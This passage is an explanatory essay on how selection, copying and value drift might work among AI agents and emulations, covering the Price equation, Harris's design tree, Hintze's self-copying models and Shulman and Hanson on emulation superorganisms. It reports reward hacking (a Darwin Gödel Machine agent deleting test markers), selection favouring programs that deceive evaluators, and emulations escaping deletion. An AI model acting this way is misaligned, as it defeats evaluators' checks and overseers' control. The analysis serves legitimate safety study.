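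Merging can also do serious damage. Gilestro followed lineages of a smaller model for six generations, with each lineage learning one new skill per generation. Lineages that had to merge with a contemporary every generation ended at 27 per cent, while those that never merged reached about 80 per cent. Part of the damage came from clashing conventions, such as one lineage answering two-way questions with "yes" or "no" and another with "1" or "2". Unlike sexually reproducing organisms, digital agents can reproduce without merging, and most do. Laufer and colleagues found merges to be much rarer than other ways of deriving one model from another.

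### Death, backups and what exactly is evolving

Most beneficial mutations in nature disappear while they are still rare. Yudkowsky cites a rule of thumb that a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population. The rest are lost by chance when their carriers die. A digital agent that fails can stay on a disk for decades, and its owner can try it again when conditions change. Selection can therefore remove a type from the working population without making it extinct. However, a stored agent earns nothing and influences nobody, and its knowledge goes out of date, so it will return only if somebody wants to run it again.

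The unit of inheritance is harder to identify. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the evolving units, and counts fine-tuning and training on another model's output as reproduction. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) instead look at the whole system around a model when they ask whether an AI deployment can evolve. *Instrumental succession* compares pre-training to Lamarckian inheritance from humans, because the expressions people use most often become part of the model's structure.

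The coding assistant's flattery might come from its weights, from a prompt that asks for a warm tone, from code that stores what each user likes to hear, or from a firm that pays its engineers bonuses based on renewals. If the firm replaces the model with a rival's, flattery that came from the weights disappears, while flattery that came from the prompt or the code carries over to the new model. If the bonuses were the cause, the engineers will probably reproduce the flattery in every model they use. Firms inherit traits poorly by Yudkowsky's standard, but a firm can keep a habit through many changes of software.

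| Feature | In organisms | In software | Effect on the analogy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying accuracy | Dozens of new mutations in every human child | Exact, if somebody checks the copy | Fewer new variants, but existing advantages last |
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Mostly deliberate changes | Faster change, shaped by the designer's aims |
| Acquired traits | Genes don't carry what a parent learned | Copies have everything saved in the file | Faster change, including for the worse |
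| Transfer between unrelated lineages | Common in bacteria, much rarer in animals | Easy for code, tools and techniques | Traits can outlive the lineage they came from |
| Generation time | Under an hour for some bacteria, decades for humans | Moments for a copy, minutes to months for a changed version | Copying speed overstates the speed of evolution |
| Sex | Usual in animals | Optional, and harmful if conventions clash | Ideas about sexual evolution carry over only in part |
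| Death | Final | A stored copy can return | Selection is reversible while the file exists |
| Unit of inheritance | Mainly genes | Weights, prompt, code or firm | Predictions depend on which unit persists |

### Why exact copies don't keep the same values

A perfect copy starts with its original's values, but it can change as it grows, learns, gains new abilities or picks up ideas from other agents. Bostrom adds that emulations might exchange mental modules, for example by buying arithmetic or even decision-making modules from a specialist firm. He says a new combination of modules may behave in ways that none of them did before.

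The makeup of a population can change even if no type multiplies faster than another. In a hypothetical population, everybody enjoys music at first. Each year 1 per cent of the music lovers lose interest, and 0.1 per cent of the others acquire it. The share of music lovers falls until the two flows balance, at about 9 per cent, even though every copy is exact and both kinds multiply at the same rate. Bostrom points out more generally that a population keeps its original values only if at least as many agents change back as change away.

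Values could also be lost when a new model learns from an old model's output instead of copying its weights. Gilestro trained an image generator on handwritten digits of thirty kinds, some of them rare, then trained a fresh copy on the images the first one produced, and repeated the process. After fifteen generations, only one kind was left. Each generation learned from a limited sample, so any kind that happened to be missing from it was lost permanently. Biologists call such chance losses genetic drift. The generator also tended to overproduce the most common kinds, so the rare ones vanished faster than they would have by chance alone. When a tenth of the training images in each generation were real, all thirty kinds survived.

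In Gilestro's mathematical version, the number of real examples matters more than their share. One real example per generation preserves about two thirds of the original diversity and ten preserve about 95 per cent, however many artificial examples accompany them. But preserving an item that occurs only once in ten thousand real examples takes about ten thousand real examples per generation. If values behave like this, which nobody has shown, those that an agent seldom expresses would disappear first.

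### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson's *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a post on Overcoming Bias, starts with a problem in how humans evolve the norms and status markers that whole societies share. Nobody can try out a new attitude to marriage alone, the way an inventor can try out a new tool, so such features improve mainly when some cultures thrive and others fail. Over the past few centuries, Hanson argues, cultures have come to change faster from within, fewer distinct ones remain, and selection among them has weakened because hardly any die of hunger or defeat. Norms can therefore drift away from what is adaptive. He sees falling fertility as one result, and estimates that a shrinking population will bring innovation to a halt after a little more than another half-century's worth of progress.

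Digital minds might have the same trouble, but Hanson thinks selection among them would be much stronger, because subsistence wages would make poverty and war threats again. He is unsure how varied their cultures would be, because easy communication pushes towards a single world culture, while different groups might handle the arrival of digital minds differently. He sees no reason for their cultures to change less from within than ours do. The main exception to this picture is a future in which people, fearing that digital minds have the wrong goals, in effect enslave them. Those minds couldn't form cultures of their own, and the whole civilisation would continue to drift. Hanson counts this as a neglected downside of AI safety work.

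Critics reply that he is describing selection acting on culture. Norms spread when people teach and imitate them, so a norm can succeed even while it harms the people who hold it. A way of life in which people spend their twenties studying, posting and teaching may spread very effectively while producing few children. On this view, selection has not weakened and culture is still adapting, but in ways that help culture spread rather than help people reproduce.

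Falling birth rates fit either account, but the two have different implications for digital agents. If Hanson is right, harsh competition among agents should bring their norms back into line with what helps them survive. If his critics are right, the outcome depends on whether harmful norms spread between agents faster than selection removes them. Suppose a norm lowers its holders' daily growth rate by 1 percentage point, but each holder converts another agent every ten days. While the norm is rare, its share of the population still grows by about 9 per cent a day. Agents that communicate constantly would be especially exposed to such norms. An isolated group might escape them, which is a reason to take Hanson's point about variety seriously even if he is wrong about drift.

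### Ways of preserving values, and what they cost

Hanson would let the values of digital minds change about as much as human values would have changed without digital minds. Anyone who wants more stability than that can use methods that are available for software but not for organisms.

The most direct way to keep an agent's values from changing is to restore a saved state at regular intervals. If an emulated lawyer is restored every New Year to her 2040 state, she keeps her 2040 values, but she also knows only the law of 2040. She could leave herself notes, but those could also introduce new norms.

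One of Gilestro's experiments hints at what a compromise might lose, though it measured skills and not values. Lineages that merged in each generation with their own ancestor from three generations earlier finished at 66 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for lineages that never merged, so merging lost part of what they had learned. Practising old skills worked much better. Each new generation trained on 150 examples of earlier skills along with 300 of the new one, and the first skill a lineage had learned never eroded. But a simple program could mark those answers right or wrong, whereas somebody would have to decide which examples of values still count as correct.

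Bostrom suggests what he calls safety pacts. Before you modify yourself, you authorise agents you trust to reverse the change if they conclude that you wouldn't have approved of it beforehand. An emulation could appoint a copy of itself and give it a fixed period to decide. The copy has to stay unchanged to judge by the old standards, so it needs its own hardware and doesn't gain the new ability. It may not understand what the upgraded agent has learned, and it may also reverse changes of mind that the agent had good reasons for.

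Choosing an overseer is also difficult. If a new overseer is copied just before each upgrade, a hundred small changes can each look acceptable and still add up to a different person. An overseer copied before the first upgrade would notice the difference, but would understand less and less of what it was judging.

To keep its values, a society could also forbid all upgrades, experiments and new forms of organisation, but it would give up almost all learning. Bostrom concedes that such a ban may be the only way to stop unwanted variants from ever arising, but he finds the resulting "fossilized world" undesirable in itself.

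AI systems that design their own successors would have to make the same choice. A commenter on Hanson's post argued that if it is hard to give an AI system the right goals, the first superhuman system should find it hard too, and might refuse to build a better version of itself because the new one could have different goals. The system could improve itself without that risk if it solved the problem its makers could not, but the commenter thought that anyone who expects this needs a separate argument for it.

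## Mathematical models of selection among programs

Take two lineages of digital agents, A and B, and let A multiply 1 per cent faster per generation. The ratio of A's numbers to B's then grows by the same factor every generation:

ratio after t generations = starting ratio × 1.01^t

If A starts as one agent in a million, it makes up half the population after about 1,390 generations. That takes 3.8 years for agents that produce a generation a day, and about 35,000 years for humans. A stays below 1 per cent of the population for about the first 930 generations, then takes another 460 to reach half and another 460 to reach 99 per cent.

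Total population size doesn't appear in the formula, so A overtakes B just as quickly in a Malthusian equilibrium as in a boom. The formula assumes that every successor is of the same type as its parent, which the Price equation doesn't require.

### The Price equation

Yudkowsky used a version of the Price equation that has only a covariance term. The full equation adds a term for differences between parents and their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the full equation in a few lines.

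Let x_n be the share of the population that belongs to type n, f_n the number of successors each member leaves (its fitness), and F the average fitness. Let z_n be type n's value for any measurable trait, such as how often an assistant flatters its users, and z'_n the average value among type n's successors.

1. Selection changes the share of type n from x_n to x_n × f_n / F.
2. The successors may differ from their parents, so the new average of the trait is the sum of (x_n × f_n / F) × z'_n over all types.
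3. Subtract the old average, which is the sum of x_n × z_n, and write z'_n as z_n + (z'_n − z_n). The result is

change in average = Σ (x_n f_n / F − x_n) z_n + Σ (x_n f_n / F)(z'_n − z_n)

The first sum is the covariance of the trait with relative fitness. In words:

change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness + average difference between successors and their parents

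The second average gives more weight to parents that leave more successors.

In the earlier example of the coding assistants, selection alone raised the average rate of flattery from 40 to 42 per cent. Suppose engineers also cut the rate from 60 to 50 per cent in each new version of the more flattering kind. These versions make up 55 per cent of the new generation, so the second term is 0.55 × −10, or −5.5 percentage points. The average falls to 36.5 per cent, even though selection favoured flattery.

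The equation holds for any population because it only divides up a change that has already happened. Frank (2025) stresses in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that it assumes nothing about causes. Frank, an evolutionary biologist, rewrites the covariance as a product of two quantities: how steeply fitness rises with the trait, and how much the trait varies in the population. If the population narrows to a single program, the steepness becomes a gradient, and the equation takes the same form as gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. The same equation can therefore describe both training and selection. But describing the change in this generation doesn't predict the change in the next, because both terms can change, so a forecast also needs a model of where new variants come from.

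### Fisher's theorem

The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. In Harris's version, it follows from the Price equation if the trait is fitness itself and successors always match their parents. The second term is then zero, and the covariance of fitness with relative fitness is a variance:

change in average fitness = variance of fitness / average fitness

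A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. If half the assistants leave 1.1 successors each and half leave 0.9, the average is 1, the variance is 0.01, and average fitness rises to 1.01 in the next generation. Without new variants, the increase stops when all remaining assistants have the highest fitness present at the start.

Higher average fitness doesn't make the agents richer or more numerous. In a Malthusian equilibrium, there are only as many agents as the machines can run, so each agent leaves one successor on average, however fit the population has become.

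### Survival of the flattest

When copying is imperfect, the type that makes the most copies can lose. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) show this with a two-type model in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection*. Effective fitness in their model is the rate of copying multiplied by the chance that a copy is correct. In one case, a fast type makes ten copies for every two made by a slow type, but any error in copying the fast type's 20-digit sequence produces the slow type. Errors don't lower the slow type's effective fitness, because its faulty copies are also slow types.

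If each digit has a 95 per cent chance of being copied correctly, 36 per cent of the fast type's copies are correct, so it leaves 3.6 correct copies on average to the other type's two and wins. At 90 per cent per digit, it leaves only 1.2 and loses. The two types are equal at about 92 per cent, which biologists call an error threshold. They have often said that mutation overpowers selection below this threshold. Tejero and colleagues argue that selection still operates there and favours the type that errors harm least.

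Longer sequences need more accurate copying. With a million digits and the same two copying rates, the fast type would lose if more than about 1.6 digits in a million were miscopied.

Harris gives a formula for a whole landscape of designs. Each possible design is a point in a space with d dimensions, and its fitness is the height of the ground there. Fitness falls away from a peak of height f_max in a bell curve of width s, and each successor lands at a random distance from its parent, typically about σ in each dimension. With ν = σ²/s², the long-run growth factor of a population living around the peak is

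λ = f_max × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

A narrow peak has a large ν because many successors land on the low ground around it. The table compares such a peak with a lower plateau that is ten times as wide.

| | Narrow peak | Broad plateau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum fitness (f_max) | 1 | 0.7 |
| ν | 1 | 0.01 |
| Long-run growth, one dimension | 0.618 | 0.666 |
| Long-run growth, ten dimensions | 0.008 | 0.425 |
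| Long-run growth if copying is perfect | 1 | 0.7 |

In one dimension, the population on the plateau grows nearly 8 per cent faster per generation than the population on the peak. If the two started equal in size, the plateau's population would make up 99 per cent of the total after about 62 generations. With ten dimensions, a successor can go wrong in more ways, and the peak's population has almost no chance. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) finds the same effect when reproduction is continuous, and adds that a population on a very high but steep peak can die out.

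Biologists have seen this happen in viruses. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, grew two populations of a virus that infects livestock. One multiplied faster, but harmful mutations reduced its growth about seven times as much as the other's. The faster population won under normal conditions. When the researchers added a chemical that causes mutations, the slower, more robust population won at doses above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second chemical also helped the slower population.

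For digital agents that make checked copies, ν is zero and the higher peak wins. Robustness matters only if something changes the agents between generations, such as when they edit their own code. A design that still works after clumsy edits could then beat a better design that most edits break. The formula can't be used to calculate the size of this advantage, because it assumes that changes are small, random and equally likely in every direction, and neither engineers nor self-editing agents make changes that way.

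### A test with self-copying language models

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, the artificial-life researcher Hintze (2026) used very small models to show that selection can also act on the accuracy of copying. Each model writes a program that, when run on a sandboxed computer, trains a new model to write the same program. The new model sometimes gets a character wrong, and these errors are the mutations.

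Hintze started with a model that copied itself poorly. Only about 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. A hundred such models received the same computing budget in each generation, trained themselves, and used what was left to produce offspring. For three generations, no more than 12 of the hundred worked. By the sixteenth generation, 92 per cent of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations were responsible, and every working model in the last generation had inherited both. Each had deleted a line break, which disabled two settings and happened to make training more effective.

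In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents solely by how few resources they used to reproduce. One mutant used very few because it barely trained its offspring, and in the seventeenth generation it filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation. This fits Tejero and colleagues' definition of effective fitness, in which fast copying doesn't increase fitness if the copies don't work.

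Accurate copying can also end evolution. In another experiment, the models passed on their weights directly, and a line in their program made small random changes to the weights. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and scored them on a simple game. Performance rose from 50 per cent to at most 60 per cent. At the highest rate most populations died out, but twelve survived by commenting out the line that made the changes, so the computer ignored it. From then on they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. When Hintze gave perfect copies a fitness of zero, all 80 populations in the new runs died out.

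One lineage also carried a list of 100 facts that had no effect on its reproduction. After 300 generations, 26 of them contained errors, and the model could answer only 84 of the 100 questions. Imperfect copying can therefore degrade traits that selection doesn't act on.

These models had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, far too few for a capable agent. Hintze also tried to have a 600-million-parameter model teach a new one. After about two days of training on a rented chip, the new model scored above chance on standard tests by roughly a third as much as its parent. Companies that want another copy of a large model will copy the file instead of teaching a new one.

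### Harris's tree of designs

Random mutation poorly describes AI systems that deliberately design their successors, so Harris replaced the landscape with a tree. Each program is a branching point, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with some probability. A successor can be completely unlike its parent, and no lineage returns to an earlier design. The tree is practically endless, since the number of different programs that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

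In this model, people control how much computing power a program's successors get, but not what the program designs. This allocation is the program's fitness. People might base it on how well the program does its job, or on their impression after talking to it.

A program's prospects depend on its descendants' fitness as well as its own. Suppose program A earns enough computing power for three successors, but its descendants each earn enough for only one. Program B earns enough for only one successor, but its descendants earn enough for 1.2 each on average. B's lineage is larger from the eighth generation on. Harris captures this with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a lineage grows per generation in the very long run. Formally, it is the geometric mean, across generations, of the average fitness within the lineage. It is 1 for A and 1.2 for B.

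A descendant's lineage exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant will produce. It can be lower, and branches where it drops shrink to a negligible share of the population. Harris calls this winnowing and illustrates it with a tree in which each program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit, and the change in fitness halves at each step. The first program has a fitness of 1, and its successors have 1.5 and 0.5. The fitter of these has successors with 1.75 and 1.25. The program at 1.25 is fitter than the original, but its descendants can never exceed 1.5, while those of its sibling can approach 2, so its lineage will shrink to a negligible share.

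### Why fitness may fall, and what would make it rise

Fitness does not necessarily increase along the tree. If each program designs exactly one successor and every successor is a little worse, fitness can fall to zero. Because only one type exists at a time, selection has no effect, and the whole change comes from the second term of the Price equation. Harris finds it odd that an AI system would design something less capable than itself, though a temporary setback may be a necessary step towards something better. A program could also design a worse successor because it is excellent at its job but poor at designing programs.

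One safeguard is to require that a minimum share η (eta) of each program's successors be at least as fit as the program itself. This gives a weak guarantee that long-run growth is at least η times the highest fitness the tree can reach. If η is 0.1 and the maximum fitness is 2, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.2.

Harris's stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest reachable value. This happens because, for any level just below that value, the tree eventually reaches a program above it, whose locked copies keep multiplying at the same high rate. Other programs either multiply more slowly or keep losing a share η of their successors to the locked programs above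 that level, which therefore take over the population.

Developers could meet the condition by always keeping some copies of each version running unchanged. But these unchanged copies design nothing new, and they eventually make up nearly the whole population. Evolution then almost stops, as it does with Hintze's frozen models, though here it does so near the best reachable design.

The proof fails if fitness has no upper limit. For example, each improved program could be vastly fitter than the last, while 10 per cent of its successors are locked copies, 10 per cent are the next great improvement and 80 per cent are useless. Average fitness would then rise without limit, even though close to 80 per cent of the programs at any time would do nothing of value.

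A very fit program also may not be useful to people. Harris shows that if average usefulness varies continuously with fitness, and no program can do unlimited harm, expected usefulness converges to the level associated with maximum fitness, which might be low. If a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, a population isn't safe even when almost all of its programs are excellent.

### Selection for capability and deception

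Harris then supposes that people evaluate the programs and can be fooled. A program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving its evaluators. The two are inherited independently, so deceptive programs are neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. With η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population converges to the maximum of both capability and deception.

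For example, suppose the most capable program earns 10 units of computing power honestly and skilful deception adds 2 more. Only a program that is both highly capable and highly deceptive reaches the maximum fitness of 12. If equally capable honest and deceptive programs start out in equal numbers, the deceptive ones make up 99 per cent of the population after about 25 generations.

The result depends heavily on adding the two contributions. If evaluators catch half of the deceptive programs and give those nothing, deception cuts average earnings from ten units to six, and the honest programs win. Deception might also take effort that a program could have put into its work. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about deception that takes little effort and is hard to detect, but not about deception in general.

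Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, because programs would then have no human judge to deceive. He accepts that programs might still exploit flaws in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. Many things people want from an AI system, such as good advice, are also hard to turn into such a task, so selection would not favor them.

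Harris also lists what the model omits. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people or other programs do, and they can't merge or reuse parts of each other's code. The last omission matters even today, since developers merge models and share code, and a program with two parents doesn't fit on a tree where each program has one.

### How fast selection, learning and search work

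Harris's theorems describe what happens eventually, while Lo and Zhao ask how long adaptation takes. In their model, each agent chooses between two actions before knowing which will succeed, much as an agent might have to commit to one of two trades before knowing which will be in demand. The first action succeeds with probability p in each generation, and the second succeeds otherwise. Agents that chose correctly all leave the same number of successors, and the rest leave none.

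Since all agents face the same conditions, a lineage that always chooses the likelier action dies out the first time the other one succeeds. A lineage does best in the long run if a fraction p of its members choose the first action. If a fraction f do so instead, the growth it loses per generation is its growth regret:

regret = p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This formula is the relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the first action succeeds 70 per cent of the time and a lineage splits evenly, p is 0.7, f is 0.5 and the regret is about 0.082 per generation. After 100 generations the lineage will typically be about 3,700 times smaller than one that chose the best split. Small errors reduce growth much less, because near the optimum the regret grows with the square of the error.

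Lo and Zhao then let the best value of f move suddenly from 0.4 to 0.6. One agent in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. The others can adapt through one of three mechanisms:

- In Darwinian evolution, no lineage changes its behaviour, and the few well-adapted agents have to outgrow the rest.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the others also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing the improvement on.
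- In agent-directed evolution, they first create one or more variants of themselves, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half of it. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before.

The table gives the average number of generations, across 200,000 simulated histories, for the population's regret to fall to a given fraction of its initial level.

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
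| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow mainly because the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. Lo and Zhao call the resulting delay the seed penalty. It has no upper limit, because selection can't spread a behaviour that no member of the population has. Learners don't need an initial well-adapted minority. Each extra variant helps less than the last, because even the best can close only half the gap.

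The ranking holds in the long run only if learning is fast enough that λ > 1 − e^(−Δ), where λ is the share of the gap that learning closes per generation and Δ is the initial regret of the badly adapted lineage. In the simulations the threshold is 0.078, just below the assumed λ of 0.1. With λ at 0.01, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to reach 1 per cent of its initial regret, longer than the 145 it would need without learning. Slow learners improve just enough to hold off the well-adapted minority that would otherwise have replaced them.

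Agent-directed evolution leads partly because of the model's assumptions. Every variant is assumed to move in the right direction, with only the distance uncertain. Blind changes to a program don't work this way. In the first lineage that Hintze followed, all 17 inexact copies were broken. Skilled designers do better than chance, but they also produce failures. The model also counts generations rather than days, so it overstates the benefit of search if testing variants makes each generation longer. On the other hand, Lo and Zhao keep the speed of learning and the reach of search fixed, whereas a system that got better at improving itself would speed up.

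### Faster progress towards the wrong target

The evaluator in this model rewards variants for approaching the correct value. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that is systematically wrong and rewards variants for approaching a different value. The agents then move towards the wrong target exactly as fast as they would have towards the right one, and extra variants get them there sooner. They improve steadily by the evaluator's measure, but their true regret stops falling at a level that further search cannot reduce.

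Selection can eventually correct the evaluator's mistake, because the minority that behaves correctly still leaves more successors per agent, but smaller mistakes take longer to correct. If the right value is 0.6 and the evaluator aims for 0.5, a correct minority that starts at one in 10,000 needs roughly 460 generations to reach half the population. If the evaluator aims for 0.55, the minority needs about 1,800 generations. The other agents get close to the wrong target within about ten generations.

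Lo and Zhao give a real example of a misdirected search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own code, one agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on to detect it. Harris expects this sort of reward hacking even with automated tests.

The slow correction also requires that real results, rather than the evaluator's opinion, determine how many successors an agent leaves. In Harris's model of deception, the people being fooled also allocate the computing power, so nothing corrects the deception. AI companies fall between these two cases. They choose which versions to release, but customers who find that a product doesn't work can stop paying for it. Customers are less likely to notice faults that harm somebody else or that make the product more pleasant to use.

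### Chance, crowding and communication

All these equations treat shares of the population as exact fractions, which is reasonable for large numbers of agents but not for the first few. In a population of a million agents, the lineage that starts as one in a million is a single agent. By the rule of thumb that Yudkowsky cites, it has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading. The takeover in 1,390 generations therefore usually doesn't happen, unless someone keeps a backup of the agent and reintroduces it if the lineage dies out.

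The models of Harris and of Lo and Zhao also give each program or behaviour a fixed fitness, however common it is. But pay in a trade falls as more copies enter it. If A's 1 per cent advantage shrinks as A becomes more common and vanishes when A reaches half the population, A's share stops growing there and B survives indefinitely. Crowding can therefore preserve variety that would disappear if fitness were fixed.

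People's reactions could also change fitness, as they do in Lo and Zhao's companion model of human and AI populations. None of the models specifies which values slow growth, so they can't predict which values selection would remove.

Of these models' simplifications, leaving out communication between agents probably distorts the results most. If each agent that has a useful habit teaches it to one other agent per generation, the habit spreads from one agent in a million to about half the population in roughly 20 generations. If the habit is only inherited and gives its lineage a 1 per cent reproductive advantage, the same spread takes 1,390 generations.

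## Groups of copies that act as one

Worker bees usually leave no offspring, but natural selection could still produce them because they raise the queen's young, which carry many of the same genes. Copies of a digital agent have even more in common than the bees in a hive, so whole groups of copies may compete for machines as single units. A group whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims is a superorganism.

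### Hamilton's rule for copies

Biologists explain the worker bee by kin selection, in which relatives affect each other's reproduction. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when it favours helping. As Birch (2017) explains in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, selection makes a trait more common if

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is one half, the chance that both inherited the same copy of a gene, and for clones it is 1.

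Suppose one copy of an agent could give its machine to another, which would produce 1.5 successors where the first would have produced one. The tendency to do this would spread among identical copies but not among siblings, who share only about half their genes, because half of 1.5 is less than one.

Helping can spread when the recipient is likely to share the trait that causes it, however similar the two are otherwise. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, point out that a new mutation has a relatedness of zero to the rest of its group. In chronic lung infections, for example, some bacteria secrete molecules that gather iron for all their neighbours, and mutants that stop secreting them spread rapidly. A copy that stops caring about its fellow copies resembles such a mutant. A fresh copy of the original file certainly has the disposition to help. But if 1 per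 cent of copies lose it each day, the chance that another copy still has it after 41 days is below two thirds, which is too low for the sacrifice to spread.

This calculation assumes that the disposition is rare among competitors. *The Meaning of Death*, a paper on cell suicide in parasites, explains that biologists measure relatedness against the average similarity of all those who interact. If nearly all contract lawyers are copies of one person, helping another copy gives their type no advantage, because the rivals are copies too. A selfish variant could then spread among them. A superorganism that defeats all its competitors may therefore lose the pressure that kept it united, unless it splits into competing groups or regularly restores itself from saved copies.

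Common descent isn't necessary either. Birch treats relatedness as a statistical association, which a "greenbeard" effect can also produce. The name comes from an imagined gene that gives people green beards and makes them help others who have one. Programs that could inspect each other's code might recognise a helpful disposition directly.

Copies with identical code won't necessarily help each other. Two copies of a lawyer are rivals if each wants the same job and paintings. Two unrelated programs that both want to cure a disease, however, might each accept deletion if the other could do the work better. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025) replaces genetic relatedness with the importance of the other agent's goal divided by the importance of one's own. Unlike genetic relatedness, this ratio can exceed 1. In a simulation where two agents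 must swap places, the one with the less important goal backs away to let the other past. The rule is meant for designers who want altruistic robots and doesn't predict whether altruism would survive competition.

The original rule does make such predictions. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* tested them in an experiment with evolving robots. The rule always correctly predicted when altruism would evolve, even though several of its usual assumptions didn't hold.

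### What emulations could gain by accepting deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that emulations willing to be deleted would be far more productive than others. People work much better at some moments than at others, so an owner could save an emulation's state regularly and pick the most productive moment. For each short task, the owner would start a copy from that moment, delete it when the task was done and give the hardware to another fresh copy. For longer jobs, the owner would let a copy learn what the job required, save it again and have copies of the trained version each do a short piece of the work. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. But this approach would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived emulations, and those that cared mainly about themselves would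 rather escape.

A superorganism could also experiment on its copies to make gains that build on one another. It could teach a million copies in different ways, test them, use the best as the template for the next round and delete the rest. It could also change the copies' software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most of these changes would leave copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. Methods that work on only one brain would keep extending its lineage's lead, because other lineages couldn't benefit from them.

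Owners could also test what a copy wants by putting it through staged situations and examining its software, then save a version whose loyalties they trusted. All copies of that version would start with the same motives and agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience could change those motives. Resetting to the saved version in this way would preserve the copies' values and let any number of them cooperate where no court could enforce an agreement.

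A superorganism, a group of copies that act as one, could prevent excess copying. A firm that improves an emulation at great expense has to earn the money back, but if the improved emulations copy themselves freely, their pay soon falls to the cost of running them. Patents and copyrights might help, but the temptation to pirate emulations would be greater than for any program today, because their labour would be a much larger share of business costs. Members of a superorganism would not need a legal threat to refrain from making extra copies, and the group could spend the profits on more experiments.

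Some people might already accept such a life. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers thought a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Even an emulation who cares only about her own future has a reason to encourage this attitude. If she is about to become two copies and cares about both equally, she will want each of them to care equally about both.

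### How a small lead becomes dominance

Less productive workers can prosper alongside a superorganism when pay is high, but not when it is close to running cost. Suppose emulations each produce one unit of work an hour, earn a dollar for it, and pay a dollar an hour for their machines. If a superorganism's members each produce 10 per cent more, it can keep adding members until pay falls to 91 cents per unit. Its members then just cover their costs, while everybody else loses nine cents an hour. If the number of machines is fixed, the superorganism can outbid the others for them. If pay had started at five dollars, a 9 per cent cut would still have left ordinary workers earning far more than their costs.

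Types that multiply slightly more slowly than others can survive for hundreds of generations, but those that can't pay for their machines disappear once their savings run out. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market. A country could ban them, but if economies doubled every few weeks, it might quickly fall behind a country that allowed them.

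Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers, each of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its inhabitants to retaliation. If those inhabitants care mainly about themselves, a 90 per cent chance of death is a disaster for each of them. A superorganism would find the loss no worse than everyday deletion, because it could build new hardware with the spoils of war and fill it with copies. If its hardware doubled every month, it would recover its numbers in a little over three months.

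The example assumes that the superorganism can quickly replace anything it cares much about. But the threat of losing its power plants, or every stored copy of its templates, could still deter it.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that sharing values is harder than Shulman supposes, especially in large groups. The parts of one brain are better integrated than the members of a species, and the members of a team agree more than the members of a nation. Values may also be hard to separate from the rest of a large mind. If its parts adapt to different circumstances, they may develop different values, and finding and removing those differences could take a lot of effort. Agents can also coordinate badly even when their values are identical.

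Hanson also argued that a group that always restarts from one template would innovate much less. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be hard to merge into one mind that keeps everything they learned. The best all-round template may do each job much worse than a specialist. Gilestro's merged models had this problem on hard tasks.

He thought property, contracts and trade would achieve most of the gains more cheaply. Farmers, for example, have long faced starvation if their land yielded too little, and more efficient farmers often outcompeted them, even though they didn't share values. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer cover its expenses. Every emulation would need property rights anyway, to protect it from theft or enslavement by other lineages, so applying them among copies of the same person would add little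 to the cost.

The objection about innovation applies mainly to a group with a single template. Shulman's definition of a superorganism requires only that members be willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, so a group could keep a hundred specialised templates and save new ones as its members learned. It would have to test the loyalties of every template, and each period of learning would give values another chance to change. Hanson's point about the difficulty of sharing values therefore still applies.

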